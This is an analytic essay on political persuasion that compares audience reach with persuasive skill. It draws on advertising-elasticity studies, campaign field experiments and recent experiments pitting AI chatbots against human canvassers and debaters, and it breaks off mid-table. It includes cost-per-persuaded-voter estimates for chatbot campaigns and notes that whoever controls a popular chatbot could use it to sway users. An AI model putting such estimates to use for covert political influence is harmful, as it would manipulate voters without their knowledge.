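Tappin's essay *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* argues that exposure varies far more than persuasiveness does, and these sums fit that argument. Suppose one post reaches 10,000 people and shifts 3 percent of them, while another reaches a million and shifts 1 percent. The first changes 300 minds and the second 10,000. Audience size is therefore a better guide to which content will have the most influence than the quality of the arguments.

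The results of Hackenburg and colleagues support the part about persuasiveness. In their first study, random laypeople shifted opinions by 4.7 points and AI models shifted them by about 12.9. A machine that beats champion debaters is therefore less than three times as persuasive as an untrained crowd worker. A campaign could match that gain by reaching three times as many equally receptive people. Hackenburg and colleagues accept this point and add that a 14-minute text conversation is hard to reproduce when nobody is paying the audience.

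But even when exposure varies enormously between posts, a campaign may not be able to increase it easily. Some posts reach a hundred times as many people as others, but the people who wrote them may not know how to do it again, and buying a hundred times the audience may cost a hundred times as much. If a campaign's budget for reach is fixed, a threefold gain in persuasiveness at no extra cost is valuable. The essay gives a good reason to doubt that persuasive skill explains which messages have had the most influence so far, but it doesn't show that a machine's extra skill would be wasted.

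Another reply is that chatbots may not need to buy their audience, because people already choose to talk to general-purpose ones. *It's the Algorithm, Stupid*, from the British defence and security think tank RUSI, describes the hundreds of millions who use tools such as ChatGPT every week as a captive audience. Hackenburg and colleagues note that some of those conversations are about politics and can shift people's views. David Rand, who has studied the effects of chatbots on voters, warned in AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026) that chatbots can persuade only people who engage with them, and that this is a high bar. It plainly is for a campaign's own chatbot, but less so for a chatbot that people already use.

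For whoever controls such a chatbot, the cost of getting someone to listen (D / e in the formula) has already been paid or is close to zero, which leaves only the 5 cents a conversation for running the model. At 14 percent of the survey effect, the price per persuaded voter then falls from $526 to $7, the same as for the video advertisement, because that also costs 5 cents a showing. One of the newer, more persuasive models would lower the price further. Repeated use could also increase the chatbot's influence. *The Paradox of Small Effects* (2023) points out that a single campaign advertisement is a tiny share of the political communication people meet in a lifetime, so small effects per advertisement are compatible with a large total influence. A chatbot that somebody consults every day could supply a much larger share.

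The $7 is a lower bound of sorts, since it assumes that the person wants to spend the conversation on the policy. Survey participants had agreed to discuss one. Someone who opens a chatbot for help with a tax form hasn't, and may well close it if it starts arguing about the minimum wage. Very few persuaders can reach this cheap audience, too. A candidate for Congress can buy texts and advertisements but has no say over what ChatGPT argues. The company that trains the model has that say, and so would anyone who gained control of it, which is the danger Chen and colleagues raise in their 2026 paper.

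## What large spending has bought

Presidential campaigns and national brands can afford far more contact than a candidate for Congress can, so if the price of contact were the main limit on persuasion, they should already have escaped it. Researchers have measured the effects of their spending and mostly found them very small, although a small effect can decide a close election. A program that made contact cheaper but no more convincing would give other persuaders roughly the same results.

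### Advertising elasticity

Because an elasticity gives the effect of a 1 percent change in advertising, larger changes have to be compounded:

*new sales = old sales × (new advertising / old advertising)^elasticity*

At an elasticity of 0.01, a company that doubles its advertising raises its sales by about 0.7 percent (2^0.01 ≈ 1.007). If it sells $500 million of soup a year, it will sell about $3.5 million more.

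Shapiro, Hitsch and Tuchman (2021), in *TV Advertising Effectiveness and Profitability*, estimated the elasticity of sales with respect to advertising for 288 consumer brands that advertise on American television. The median was 0.014 and the mean 0.023. Earlier reviews that averaged published studies had reported more than 0.15. Experiments from the 1980s that randomly varied the advertisements households saw had given 0.05 for established products.

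| Elasticity | Source | Sales gain from doubling advertising | Sales gain from 100 times the advertising |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.014 | Median of 288 brands, 2010–2014 | 1.0% | 6.7% |
| 0.023 | Mean of the same brands | 1.6% | 11% |
| 0.05 | Household experiments, 1982–1988 | 3.5% | 26% |
| 0.15 | Older reviews of published studies | 11% | 100% |

The last column applies the formula far beyond anything these brands tried, so it is only an illustration. A brand that advertised a hundred times as much would double its sales if the older reviews were right, but would gain about 7 percent at the newer median.

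### Brands that can afford to advertise

Shapiro and colleagues matched television advertising to weekly sales in 12,671 stores. Companies advertise most where and when they expect to sell most, so a simple comparison would count sales that were coming anyway as effects of the advertisements. To avoid this, the researchers relied on chance differences in when and where advertisements ran. Advertisers buy as much as 80 percent of their airtime well in advance, often in bulk, and later have to take whatever slots are left, so whether Denver or Dallas gets more soup advertisements in a particular week is partly luck. Once the researchers allowed for differences between stores, seasons and months, the median elasticity fell from 0.030 to 0.014. A second method, which compared stores near the boundary between two television markets, produced almost the same estimate.

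Two thirds of the elasticities were statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a brand with the median elasticity, 0.014, loses money on extra advertising. The median brand spends 2.8 percent of its sales revenue on television advertising, so an extra dollar of advertising brings in about 0.014 / 0.028, or 50 cents, of extra sales. If 30 percent of that is profit, the brand gets 15 cents back and loses 85. Shapiro and colleagues did the full calculation for each brand and found a median loss of 88 cents per dollar on an average week's advertising.

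This brand would need an elasticity of 0.028 / 0.30, or about 0.09, to break even. A manager who trusted the older reviews would expect each advertising dollar to return about $1.60 and would keep spending. Shapiro and colleagues think inflated estimates like these may be one reason for the waste, since returns on advertising are hard to measure. They also suspect that some managers would rather not learn that their campaigns lose money.

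A 1 percent price cut raised the median brand's sales by about 1.6 percent. The brand would have to triple its television advertising to get the same gain.

Online advertising can look much more effective than it is for a similar reason. Someone who types "eBay" into a search engine already intends to visit the site, so if they click on an advertisement at the top of the page and buy something, the advertisement seems to have produced the sale. Blake, Nosko and Tadelis (2015), in *Consumer Heterogeneity and Paid Search Effectiveness*, tested eBay's search advertising in large field experiments. Advertisements tied to the company's own name had no measurable short-term benefit. Those tied to other search terms influenced new and infrequent customers, but most of the money was spent on frequent customers, whom they didn't influence. The true returns were a fraction of non-experimental estimates.

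### Television advertising in elections

Small effects may matter more in politics, because a candidate who gets 50.1 percent of the vote wins the office. Individual advertisements do have small effects. In *The small effects of political advertising are small*, Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020) tested 49 advertisements on 34,000 people in 59 survey experiments during the 2016 presidential campaign. In most weeks they showed some people one or two current campaign advertisements and others a car insurance advertisement. On average, a campaign advertisement moved opinion of the candidate it promoted or attacked by 0.049 points on a five-point scale. It moved voting intentions by 0.7 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.7, so the true effect on votes could be zero.

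Inattention doesn't explain these results. *Errata On Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020)* reports that between 91 and 96 percent of the people shown a campaign advertisement remembered seeing one, compared with 2 to 4 percent of the control group. The researchers also found no large group of voters who were more susceptible than average. Democrats, Republicans and independents responded about equally, and attack ads worked about as well as promotional ones.

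But voters in a real campaign see dozens of advertisements. Spenkuch and Toniatti (2018), in *Political Advertising and Election Results*, measured the cumulative effect in the presidential elections of 2004, 2008 and 2012. Campaigns buy television time for whole media markets, which are groups of counties around a big city, so voters in neighbouring counties of the same state can see very different numbers of advertisements if the counties belong to different markets. The border counties make up about 5 percent of a market's population on average, so a campaign is unlikely to have bought time with them in mind.

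Spenkuch and Toniatti compared such neighbours and found that the total amount of advertising had almost no effect on turnout. But when the average person saw about 22 more advertisements for one candidate than for the other, that candidate's margin rose by about half a percentage point.

A rough calculation turns this into an elasticity. In the last 60 days of these campaigns, the average American saw about 8.4 political advertisements a week on television, or 72 in total. If each side supplied 36, then 22 more is a 61 percent increase for one side. Adding half a point to the margin adds a quarter of a point to the candidate's own share, and raising that share from 50 percent to 50.25 is a gain of 0.5 percent. Dividing 0.5 by 61 gives an elasticity of about 0.01, slightly below the median for the brands, though a gain that would hardly matter to a soup company would decide a close state.

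*The Effect of Television Advertising in United States Elections* (Sides, Vavreck and Warshaw, 2022) found that advertising had much larger effects in races lower down the ballot than in presidential ones. It covered elections from 2000 to 2018, for offices from president down to state treasurer, partly by using the same kind of boundary. The finding fits Kalla and Broockman's view that contact does little once voters know a lot about the candidates.

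The two teams disagree about how the advertisements work. Spenkuch and Toniatti think much of the effect comes from changing which side's supporters turn out, while Sides and colleagues attribute it mainly to persuasion. If Spenkuch and Toniatti are right, some of the effect of television spending isn't a change of opinion.

### Two tests of digital campaigns

In 2020, researchers randomized an entire digital advertising programme person by person. *A 2 million-person, campaign-wide field experiment* (Aggarwal, Allen and colleagues, 2023) describes the programme, an $8.9 million effort to persuade people in five battleground states to vote for Joe Biden and against Donald Trump. The campaign ran on social media for eight months and focused on people with moderate or low levels of political information, whom it considered persuadable. The average person in the treatment group was shown its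 ads 754 times.

The researchers measured turnout, not vote choice, and found no average change. Turnout rose by 0.4 percentage points among people whom a statistical model classed as leaning towards Biden (standard error 0.2) and fell by 0.3 points among those leaning towards Trump (standard error 0.3). This matches the pattern Spenkuch and Toniatti describe, on a very small scale. Spread over all 2 million people, the budget comes to $4.45 each, so the programme spent at least that much on each person in the treatment group. At four extra voters per thousand Biden leaners, each extra voter cost more than $1,100. This estimate leaves out Trump leaners who may have stayed at home and anybody who changed sides, so the campaign may have got better value than it suggests.

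In the most recent large experiment, reported in *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram*, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2026) worked with Meta to remove all political advertisements from the feeds of randomly chosen users for the six weeks before the 2020 election and replace them with other advertisements. The study included 36,906 Facebook users and 25,925 Instagram users. The Facebook control group saw an average of 23 political advertisements a week.

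Removing political advertisements had no detectable effect on political knowledge, polarization, donations, turnout or opinions of the candidates. The results rule out a change of more than about 0.7 percentage points in turnout. This may be partly because the campaigns weren't mainly trying to persuade anybody. Of the presidential advertisements that the Facebook control group saw, 46 percent asked for donations and 26 percent aimed to persuade. Campaigns showed most of the presidential advertisements to their own supporters, and independents saw the fewest.

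This pattern could also hide effects on votes. If Biden's advertisements made Democrats more likely to vote for Biden and Trump's made Republicans more likely to vote for Trump, those effects would partly offset each other in an average over everyone. Allcott and colleagues therefore estimated the effect on votes for the party each person favoured. Seeing all of the advertisements, compared with none, gained that party about 2 net votes per 100 people, with an interval from −0.2 to 4.2, which only just includes zero. A supporter who turns out counts as one net vote, and a voter who switches sides counts as two.

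Facebook advertising may have been a good buy for each campaign while making hardly any visible difference to the country. The control group saw only about $1.39 of net advertising per person for its own side, so the effect works out at 14 net votes per $1,000, or about $70 a vote, with an interval from slightly below zero to 30 votes per $1,000. Spenkuch and Toniatti's figure for television is about 6 votes per $1,000.

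The estimate also affects the price comparison between advertisements and chatbots. It is about 0.35 net votes per thousand showings, or 0.93 counting only advertisements from groups with financial ties to a presidential race. Chen and colleagues assumed that a video advertisement keeps 1 percent of its survey effect, which implies 0.5 votes per thousand showings, while the median expert's 14 percent implies 7. The Facebook result is much closer to the 1 percent assumption, which makes chatbots compare more favorably on price, although a donation request in a news feed is not the same as a 30-second video.

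Other digital experiments are too imprecise to settle the question. Coppock, Green and Porter (2022) tested Facebook and Instagram advertisements in Florida's 2018 congressional elections and found a very small effect on vote share. But they bought only about 1.1 million showings, which could hardly have changed vote share much in any case. The estimate is −0.4 votes per thousand showings with a standard error of 8, so even a very effective advertisement could have produced that result.

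### The last dollar and the whole budget

A company can lose money on its last dollar of advertising and still profit from its advertising overall. Shapiro and colleagues calculated both returns for each brand by comparing its actual advertising with the same schedule minus one week, and then with no advertising at all. At a 30 percent profit margin, the median brand got back 12 cents per dollar from an average week and 43 cents per dollar from the whole schedule. A single week's advertising recovered its cost for 12 percent of brands, and the whole schedule did for 34 percent.

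The first advertisements have more effect than later ones because someone who has seen none learns more from the next one than someone who has seen fifty. The researchers' main model assumes these diminishing returns, and few large brands ever stop advertising completely, so the figures for the whole budget are less certain. For more than half the brands, the data can't show whether advertising as a whole makes or loses money.

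Similarly, one more contact in a presidential race does very little, but Enos and Fowler (2015) estimate that the 2012 campaign as a whole raised turnout by 7 to 8 percentage points in the most heavily targeted states, or about 2.6 million additional voters. Since Spenkuch and Toniatti found that television hardly affects total turnout, most of the increase presumably came from other work, such as knocking on doors. Enos and Fowler note that their estimate covers only turnout, not how well campaigns persuade.

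How much a cheap machine persuader could add therefore depends on how much campaigning voters already receive. In a presidential battleground, it would add to hundreds of advertisements and several visits, where returns are lowest. In a water board election, it might be the only campaigning voters hear.

### Why more money may change nothing

When spending rises and opinion doesn't move, the audience may be saturated, rivals' efforts may cancel out, or the messages may be poor. Each explanation has different implications for whether a machine could do better.

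In a saturated audience, the people a message could persuade have already been persuaded or were on the persuader's side from the start. eBay's frequent customers and Facebook partisans fit this description, and the contrast between presidential and lesser races is also consistent with saturation. Among the digital experiments that Allcott and colleagues compare, the largest estimate is 23 votes per thousand showings, with a standard error of 14. It comes from Mexican municipal elections in 2018, where advertisements told voters how their local government had performed. Voters there may have known less beforehand. Cheaper contact can't do much to persuade a saturated audience, and people may tire of an advertisement they see too often. A machine would help only if it found people who hadn't yet heard the argument.

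Cancelling happens when voters respond to the gap between two campaigns. From Spenkuch and Toniatti's estimate,

*change in margin (points) ≈ 0.5 × (A − B) / 22*

where A and B are the numbers of advertisements the average voter sees from each side. If both sides show 60, the change is zero. If both show 600, it is still zero, and an observer would conclude that 540 extra advertisements per voter from each side had been useless. But a campaign that stopped at 60 while its rival went on to 82 would lose half a point. Each side has a reason to keep spending even if both would do just as well by agreeing to stop. The two-sided increase to 600 is well outside the data, but Spenkuch and Toniatti do find signs that each additional advertisement has about the same effect as the last.

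In Florida in 2000, George W. Bush's campaign ran twice as many advertisements as Al Gore's and won the state, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes. Spenkuch told Pavlus, in *To Rally Your Base, Buy Air Time*, that with equal advertising Bush would have lost about 2 percent of the vote relative to Gore. That figure relies on an estimate from later elections, but even a tenth of the effect would have changed the result.

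Shapiro and colleagues found that a brand's advertising had tiny effects even with its rivals' advertising held constant, so rival ads cancelling each other out is a poor explanation for the small effects. The effect of the leading competitor's advertising on a brand's sales also centred on zero, though it varied a lot. Some competitors' ads seemed to take customers away, while others seemed to bring new shoppers to the whole category.

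If rival campaigns do cancel each other out, cheap machine persuasion favours whichever gets it first. A campaign that could hold a million conversations while its opponent still relied on volunteers would have a real advantage. It would lose that advantage once the opponent bought the same software, and voters would then receive twice as many messages.

The messages themselves may also be poor. The 2016 experiments are some evidence that this is hard to fix, because 49 professional advertisements with different sponsors and styles all had small effects. Campaigns also use tests to choose their advertisements. Hewitt et al. (2024) describe a large archive of randomized tests that the firm Swayable ran on campaigns' own advertisements. Swayable worked on every US Senate race rated a toss-up in 2020 and 2022.

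Yet these are all versions of one product, a short video that can't answer questions. In the 2016 tests, average effects on voting intentions also varied across experiments, with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, nearly three times the average effect. That spread could be due to chance (p = 0.07), but if it is real, the best advertisements were much better than the typical one. Newer chatbots also outperformed campaign videos in the 2026 experiments by Chen and colleagues, so the people who watched the videos could evidently have been persuaded further. Of the three explanations, only poor messages would therefore give a better machine persuader a lasting advantage, and that advantage would come from the content of its messages rather than its low price.

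Evidence from large budgets is least informative about the people whom cost has kept out. The 288 brands all came from the 500 best-selling in American shops, and a presidential campaign is the best-funded kind of contest. Both already reach their audiences often, so it isn't surprising that more contact does little for them. A candidate for state treasurer may have no money for television, even though Sides and colleagues found that advertising works best in that kind of race. A conversation that costs 5 cents could matter a good deal to that candidate, if voters answer the text message inviting them to have it.

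## Measuring skill, consistency and fatigue

A cheap chatbot that argues no better than a volunteer lets a campaign hold more conversations of the same quality. A machine could also improve the conversations, because everyone who replies gets the same persuader, whereas a campaign with human staff sends its best canvasser to some voters and its worst to others. The size of this gain depends on how much human persuaders differ in skill. If the best canvasser is only slightly better than average, a campaign staffed entirely by tireless copies of the best would do only slightly better than it does now.

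### How luck inflates a ranking

The obvious way to find the best persuader is to rank everyone by how far opinion moved among the people they talked to. A ranking like this tends to make persuaders look more different than they are, because some of them happen to get easier audiences. The between-persuader spread is the standard deviation of true effectiveness once this luck has been removed. If every persuader holds the same number of conversations, then on average

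*(spread in the ranking)² = (true spread)² + s² / n*

where s is the standard deviation of results from one conversation to the next, and n is the number of conversations each persuader holds.

Suppose 56 persuaders are equally good, and each raises agreement with a policy by an average of 8 points on a 100-point scale. Results have a standard deviation of 18 points from one conversation to the next, and each persuader holds 18 conversations. Luck alone would give the persuaders' average scores a standard deviation of 18/√18, or 4.2 points. The luckiest of the 56 would typically score about 18 points and the unluckiest about −2. A campaign that hired only the top scorer would still average 8 points in the next batch of conversations, as it would with any of the others.

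Rankings of debaters can also reflect luck. *This House Debates AI* (Belluzzo, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) had the language model Llama 3.1 405B debate 20 experienced humans. The model won 51.2 percent of the time and ranked sixth of 21 on average score. But there were only 100 debates, or about five per human. If all 20 people had been as good as the model, about ten would have finished above it by luck, so sixth place is poor evidence that five of them were better.

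Researchers can correct for luck by pulling each persuader's score towards the group average. The share of a persuader's lead that survives the correction is

*(true spread)² / ((true spread)² + s² / n)*

In the example of 18 conversations each, half of the measured lead reflects real skill if the true spread in skill is 4.2 points, but less than 3 percent does if the spread is 0.7 points.

### AI against laypeople, canvassers and champions

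The experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues allow comparisons between individual persuaders and between groups of them. Across four experiments, 6,923 people held 18,978 text conversations between October 2025 and May 2026. The first three measured opinions on ten British policy proposals. The fourth measured donations to charity, where AI also did better. Participants rated their agreement before and after the conversation on a 0–100 scale, averaged over three questions. Each conversation on the study's website ran for up to ten turns, and participants could leave after the second. Nobody could paste text into the chat, which stopped the human persuaders from getting an AI to write for them.

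The AI persuaders were six models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. The researchers told them to rely on information, the approach that had worked best in earlier research. The human persuaders came from four groups:

- Random laypeople were British workers from Prolific. The best tenth earned a £10 bonus.
- Selected laypeople had come through a four-round persuasion tournament that began with 1,154 Prolific workers and took three weeks. Roughly the top tenth went on to face the AI.
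- Professional canvassers worked for a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers.
- Elite debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the ten policies themselves, by vote, and the researchers paid them for about eight hours of preparation each.

The last three groups also competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Selected laypeople and debaters earned a bonus for each conversation as well, and the bonus rose with their effectiveness relative to AI.

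| Group | People | Conversations | Hourly pay | Notice of the issues | Effect against control, points (95% interval) | AI's lead, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | 1,108 | £12 | None | 4.7 (3.3 to 6.1) | 8.2 |
| Selected laypeople | 87 | 993 | £24 | 4 days | 7.2 (5.8 to 8.7) | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 975 | £140 | 7 days | 6.9 (5.4 to 8.5) | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 1,030 | £30 | 21 days | 8.3 (6.8 to 9.7) | 4.6 |

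These leads imply that the AI's effect was about 12.9 points. The researchers also analysed the first two experiments separately to compare individuals, and in that analysis the effect was 13.9 points. The intervals for the three stronger human groups overlap, so their order is uncertain. Canvassers who had held thousands of conversations did about as well as crowd workers who had practised for three hours.

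AI's lead was also consistent. It held on all ten policies, by about 3 to 10 points, and in 45 of the 49 participant subgroups the researchers examined. A campaign would value that consistency, but a program's mistakes are consistent too. If it handles one argument badly, it does so in every conversation where that argument comes up, whereas human canvassers make different mistakes from one another.

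### What a star persuader adds

Some individuals could be much more persuasive than the average, so Hackenburg and colleagues estimated the effectiveness of each human persuader in the first two experiments, correcting for luck. They had 318 estimates for 275 people, because 43 debaters returned for a second round after coaching. Even the highest estimate, 9.9 points for a coached debater, was 4 points below AI's. It was only 0.2 points above the average for coached debaters, which suggests that the correction removes much of any individual's apparent lead.

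When the researchers repeated the analysis without the correction, 3 of the 318 estimates were significantly above AI's at the 5 percent level. If every persuader had truly been as persuasive as AI, about 16 estimates would have passed that test by chance.

The pooled between-persuader spread was about 0.7 points. If true effectiveness follows a bell curve, somebody at the threshold of the top 1 percent is 2.33 standard deviations above average, which is worth

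*2.33 × 0.7 ≈ 1.6 points*

A campaign that replaced all its random laypeople with people this good would raise its effect by about a third, from 4.7 points to 6.3. For debaters, the effect would rise from 8.3 to 9.9. Replacing the laypeople with AI would add about 9 points.

The campaign would also have to find these people. Judging by the width of the study's confidence intervals, results varied by roughly 18 points from one conversation to the next. It would take about 660 conversations for the chance error in a persuader's average result to fall to the size of the true differences between persuaders. At 14 minutes each, that is nearly four weeks of full-time talking. Few campaigns last long enough to test many canvassers this way.

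The figure of 0.7 is uncertain. For the debaters, the statistical model estimated a spread of exactly zero, meaning the data couldn't distinguish one debater from another, so the researchers used the pooled figure instead. For the selected laypeople, they put the chance that a new member of the group would beat AI at 0.09 percent, which implies a spread of about 2 points. A rough calculation from the number of conversations suggests that a pooled spread as high as 2 points would also fit the data. With that spread, the top 1 percent would be 4.7 points better than average, three times the first estimate. A debater that good would reach 13 points and still fall slightly short of AI.

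### Why groups differ more than individuals

Debaters beat random laypeople by 3.6 points, about five times the estimated spread among individuals. Selected laypeople did 2.5 points better than random ones. These gaps seem odd if talent matters so little, particularly the second, since both groups of laypeople came from the same pool of workers.

Selection alone can't easily explain that gap. The top tenth of a bell curve averages 1.75 standard deviations above the mean, so if skill had a standard deviation of 0.7 points, a tournament that picked the top tenth without error would raise the average by about 1.2 points. A real tournament also promotes lucky people. If it judged each person on about 13 conversations, the number the finalists had held, the gain would be only about 0.2 points. Even if the standard deviation of skill were 2 points, the gain would be about 1.3 points, half the gap.

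The rest presumably comes from things that members of a group have in common. Selected laypeople were paid twice as much per hour as random ones and had larger bonuses, four days' notice of the issues and three hours of practice. Debaters had three weeks' notice and paid time for research. These advantages raise the whole group's performance, so they contribute little to the differences within it. The experiment can't show which advantages mattered, because the researchers didn't assign pay or preparation at random. High pay wasn't enough by itself, since canvassers earned by far the most per hour and did no better than selected laypeople.

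Preparation therefore looks more promising than a search for natural talent, at least among people who have already agreed to do the job. AI's lead may also have little to do with eloquence, since AI models limited to human typing speed and message lengths did no better than coached debaters.

The design may have hidden some human skill too. Canvassers normally work by voice or face to face, where they can hear hesitation and build rapport. But Hackenburg and colleagues note that earlier studies found only a small advantage for video over text in political messages, and no gain from adding skilled, non-judgmental listening to video conversations. The chat rules may also have slowed people down. They couldn't type while waiting for a reply, and they couldn't paste in prepared answers, as someone texting voters for a campaign could.

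The human persuaders were also strangers to their audience. A friend's message may work better than a stranger's, and a doctor has a standing with patients that debaters and chatbots lack. AI's lead over strangers may therefore not extend to people the audience already trusts.

Finally, participants earned about £12 an hour for taking part, which gave them a reason to stay. On a doorstep, much of a canvasser's skill may lie in keeping people from ending the conversation. Two canvassers with equally good arguments would get very different results if one held the attention of twice as many people. In the earlier formula, canvassers could differ in engagement rate as well as in effect per engaged person, and the 0.7 points measures only the second. The spread between canvassers in the field could therefore be considerably larger.

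### Volunteers, professionals and their scripts

Telephone campaigns offer a check on results from paid surveys, though the evidence is mostly about turnout rather than opinion. In the early experiments, volunteers did better than paid callers. Nickerson (2006), in *Volunteer Phone Calls Can Increase Turnout*, found that volunteers' calls raised turnout by 3.8 percentage points across eight experiments, while calls by commercial firms seemed to do almost nothing. A plausible explanation was that volunteers sounded more sincere.

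In *Quality Is Job One*, Nickerson (2007) compared professional and volunteer phone banks that ran at the same time during the 2002 congressional elections, with over 100,000 voters assigned at random. In this experiment, the professionals raised turnout and the volunteers were ineffective. Nickerson attributed the difference to the quality of the calls, since someone had monitored the professionals' pace and made sure they held a conversation instead of reciting a message. Tone and timing seemed to matter more than the particular message.

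The phone banks in that experiment used different scripts, so the callers' effect is hard to separate from the scripts'. In *Get-Out-the-Vote Phone Calls*, Ha and Karlan (2008) used a single commercial phone bank and varied only the script. It called voters in North Carolina and Missouri in the week before the 2004 election, using one of three scripts. A standard reminder raised turnout by 1.0 percentage point among people reached. A longer, more conversational script raised it by 3.3 points, or 2.3 after adjusting for voters' past turnout and other characteristics. A third script, which was longer still and asked people to get their neighbours to vote, raised turnout by 1.3 points, or 1.9 after adjustment. More conversation didn't always help, which Ha and Karlan attributed to the third script's lack of focus.

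Ha and Karlan also reviewed nine earlier studies of standard professional calls. The results varied no more than chance would produce, so there was no sign that one ordinary phone bank was better than another. They varied more than that only when Ha and Karlan added Nickerson's carefully managed professionals, whose calls had an effect of about 5 points. As in the chat experiment, the detectable differences were between ways of working. But each estimate averages many callers, so it can't show how much individuals within one phone bank differed.

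The best evidence that ordinary volunteers can also change opinions comes from Barack Obama's re-election campaign. Nickerson (2025), in *Persuasion and Persistence*, describes how the campaign randomly assigned voters in 19 states to receive a call or not in January and February 2012. The campaign let anyone who turned up make calls, and gave all the callers the same script and similar training. Among the people reached who had a preference between the two parties, the calls raised support for Obama by 5.3 percentage points, with a standard error of 2.1. Political scientists had predicted that such volunteers would persuade badly because they were much more liberal than the voters they called.

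So unscreened amateurs with a common script could have a respectable effect, at least early in a campaign and a few days after the call. Nickerson adds, as an observation about the campaign rather than a result of the experiment, that these callers were slightly more experienced than autumn volunteers, but that newcomers mostly catch up after a night or two of calling. If this is right, a machine that starts out fully trained saves a campaign only a couple of evenings of practice per volunteer.

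Customer support managers can measure every worker's output, which makes differences in skill visible. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025), in *Generative AI at Work*, studied 5,172 support agents at a company that introduced an AI assistant in stages. With the assistant, agents resolved 15 percent more problems per hour on average. Less experienced and less skilled agents worked faster, and the quality of their work improved. The most skilled agents became slightly faster, but the quality of their work fell slightly.

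An earlier version of the study, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023), found a 34 percent gain for novices and low-skilled agents, and some evidence that the assistant passed on the best agents' habits. A campaign might likewise use AI to bring weak canvassers up to standard without replacing them. But an agent who resolves a billing problem is helping somebody who wants it resolved, and the 15 percent measures output per hour, which doesn't translate into points of opinion change.

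### Whether persuaders tire

Human persuaders in the chat experiments often held several conversations in a row, and Hackenburg and colleagues found no decline in their effectiveness as they went on. This suggests that fatigue is not a problem in short sessions, but the experiments did not test anything like a ten-hour shift. The website was open for four hours a day, enough for at most about 17 conversations of typical length, and debaters averaged 18 each over the whole first experiment.

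Even within a session, the study could have missed a modest decline. The first two experiments contain about 4,200 conversations with human persuaders. Comparing the earlier and later halves of each person's conversations would give a margin of error of roughly 1.1 points, or about 15 percent of a typical human effect. Practice may also have hidden some fatigue, if people got better at the task while growing tired. To separate the two, a researcher could randomly assign experienced persuaders to shorter or longer shifts, then compare the final hour of the longer shifts with the same hour worked by persuaders who had just started a shift. Comparing morning with evening would not be enough, because different people answer the phone in the evening.

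Telephone and doorstep work may be more tiring than chatting online. In the Obama experiment, volunteers dialled more than six numbers for every call they completed. The chat website supplied willing participants, so its persuaders hardly ever faced refusals. A caller worn down by refusals might sound flat by the time somebody listened, or go home early.

Removing fatigue could raise a persuader's average effect by only a limited amount. Suppose the effect falls steadily over a shift and ends 20 percent below its starting level. The average over the shift is then 90 percent of the starting level, so removing the fatigue would raise the average by about 11 percent. Even if the effect fell by half, which would be severe, removing the fatigue would raise the average by a third.

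The same method can combine skill and fatigue. The random laypeople's effect of 4.7 points would rise to 6.3 if they all performed at the threshold of the top 1 percent. If the original figure also concealed a 20 percent decline over each session, removing that decline would bring the effect to about 7 points, half of AI's 13.9. Making every human persuader that skilled and tireless would therefore leave most of the measured gap in place.

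A program's stamina may do more to increase the number of conversations than to improve their quality. The program can answer at any hour and talk to thousands of people at once, but the number of people who reply still limits how many conversations it has.

### An average that hides newer machines

AI's large lead in these experiments seems to conflict with *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025), which found no significant difference between AI and human persuaders. The meta-analysis combined 12 comparisons from seven studies, with 17,422 participants in total. The average difference was 0.02 standard deviations in AI's favour (p = 0.53), or half a point on a 100-point scale where opinions have a standard deviation of 25 points. By the same conversion, the leads of 4.6 to 8.2 points found by Hackenburg and colleagues are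 about 0.2 to 0.3 standard deviations.

Much of the conflict comes from what the review compared. Its search ended in May 2025, and five of its 12 comparisons used GPT-3 or GPT-3.5. Seven tested a single written message, so the machine couldn't answer objections or supply more information on request. Two measured how persuasive people thought a message was, which is a poor guide to whether it changed their minds. Almost half the participants came from the 2025 experiments by Chen and colleagues, where the human side was a video and the chatbot used a model that newer ones have surpassed.

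About 76 percent of the variation among the 12 results was beyond what chance would explain, so the average of nearly zero describes a mixture of wins and losses. Hölbling and colleagues tested whether the language model, the format or the subject accounted for the differences. No single factor did so significantly, but together they explained 82 percent of the variation between studies. However, a statistical model with that many categories can fit 12 results well by chance.

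One experiment outside the review suggests that even an older model could beat professionals at writing a fixed message. Hackenburg, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing the persuasiveness of role-playing large language models and human experts*, showed 4,955 Americans messages about vaccine mandates, election fraud and deportation, written by GPT-4 or by political consultants. GPT-4's messages were about 3 points more effective when arguing for a position and 2.4 points more effective when arguing against one. The consultants had written their messages in advance, so typing speed can't explain the difference. GPT-4's lead depended heavily on the position it defended. It beat the consultants by about 6 points when arguing against vaccine mandates but had no significant lead when arguing for them.

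## Testing knowledge and the handling of objections

A political consultant who writes a message in advance never has to answer the reader, but a canvasser does, and eventually someone raises an objection that isn't in the script. *Kako razbiti teorije zarote*, the Slovenian translation of an essay on conspiracy theories by Costello, Pennycook and Rand, gives an example. People who doubt the official account of the September 11 attacks often point out that jet fuel doesn't burn hot enough to melt steel. The researchers' chatbot agrees, then adds a figure that few people know from memory. According to the American Institute of Steel Construction, burning jet fuel can reduce steel's strength by more than half, which is enough to bring down a tower.

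A human persuader may not know the answer to an objection, may need several minutes to find it, or may know it and still have to type it out. A machine largely escapes all three limits. Humans can reduce them too, with better briefing to supply missing facts, a searchable file to find answers faster, and prepared text to save typing. The clearest experiment so far concerns throughput, the amount of text a persuader can produce in a given time.

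### Slowing the machine down

In the 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, elite debaters wrote replies of 54 words on average and spent about 95 seconds on each. The AI models wrote 294 words almost instantly. At the debaters' pace, a reply that long would take more than eight minutes.

When the models were held to roughly that length and speed, they only tied with the coached debaters, with a difference of 0.0 points (interval −1.7 to 1.6). Those debaters had spent two four-hour sessions with a tool that let them chat with the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. Unrestricted AI beat slowed AI by 4.2 points.

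| Persuader | Words per reply | Seconds per reply | Replies per conversation | Claims per conversation | Words per claim | Effect, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coached debaters | 59 | 110 | 4.7 | about 4.6 | about 60 | 9.7 |
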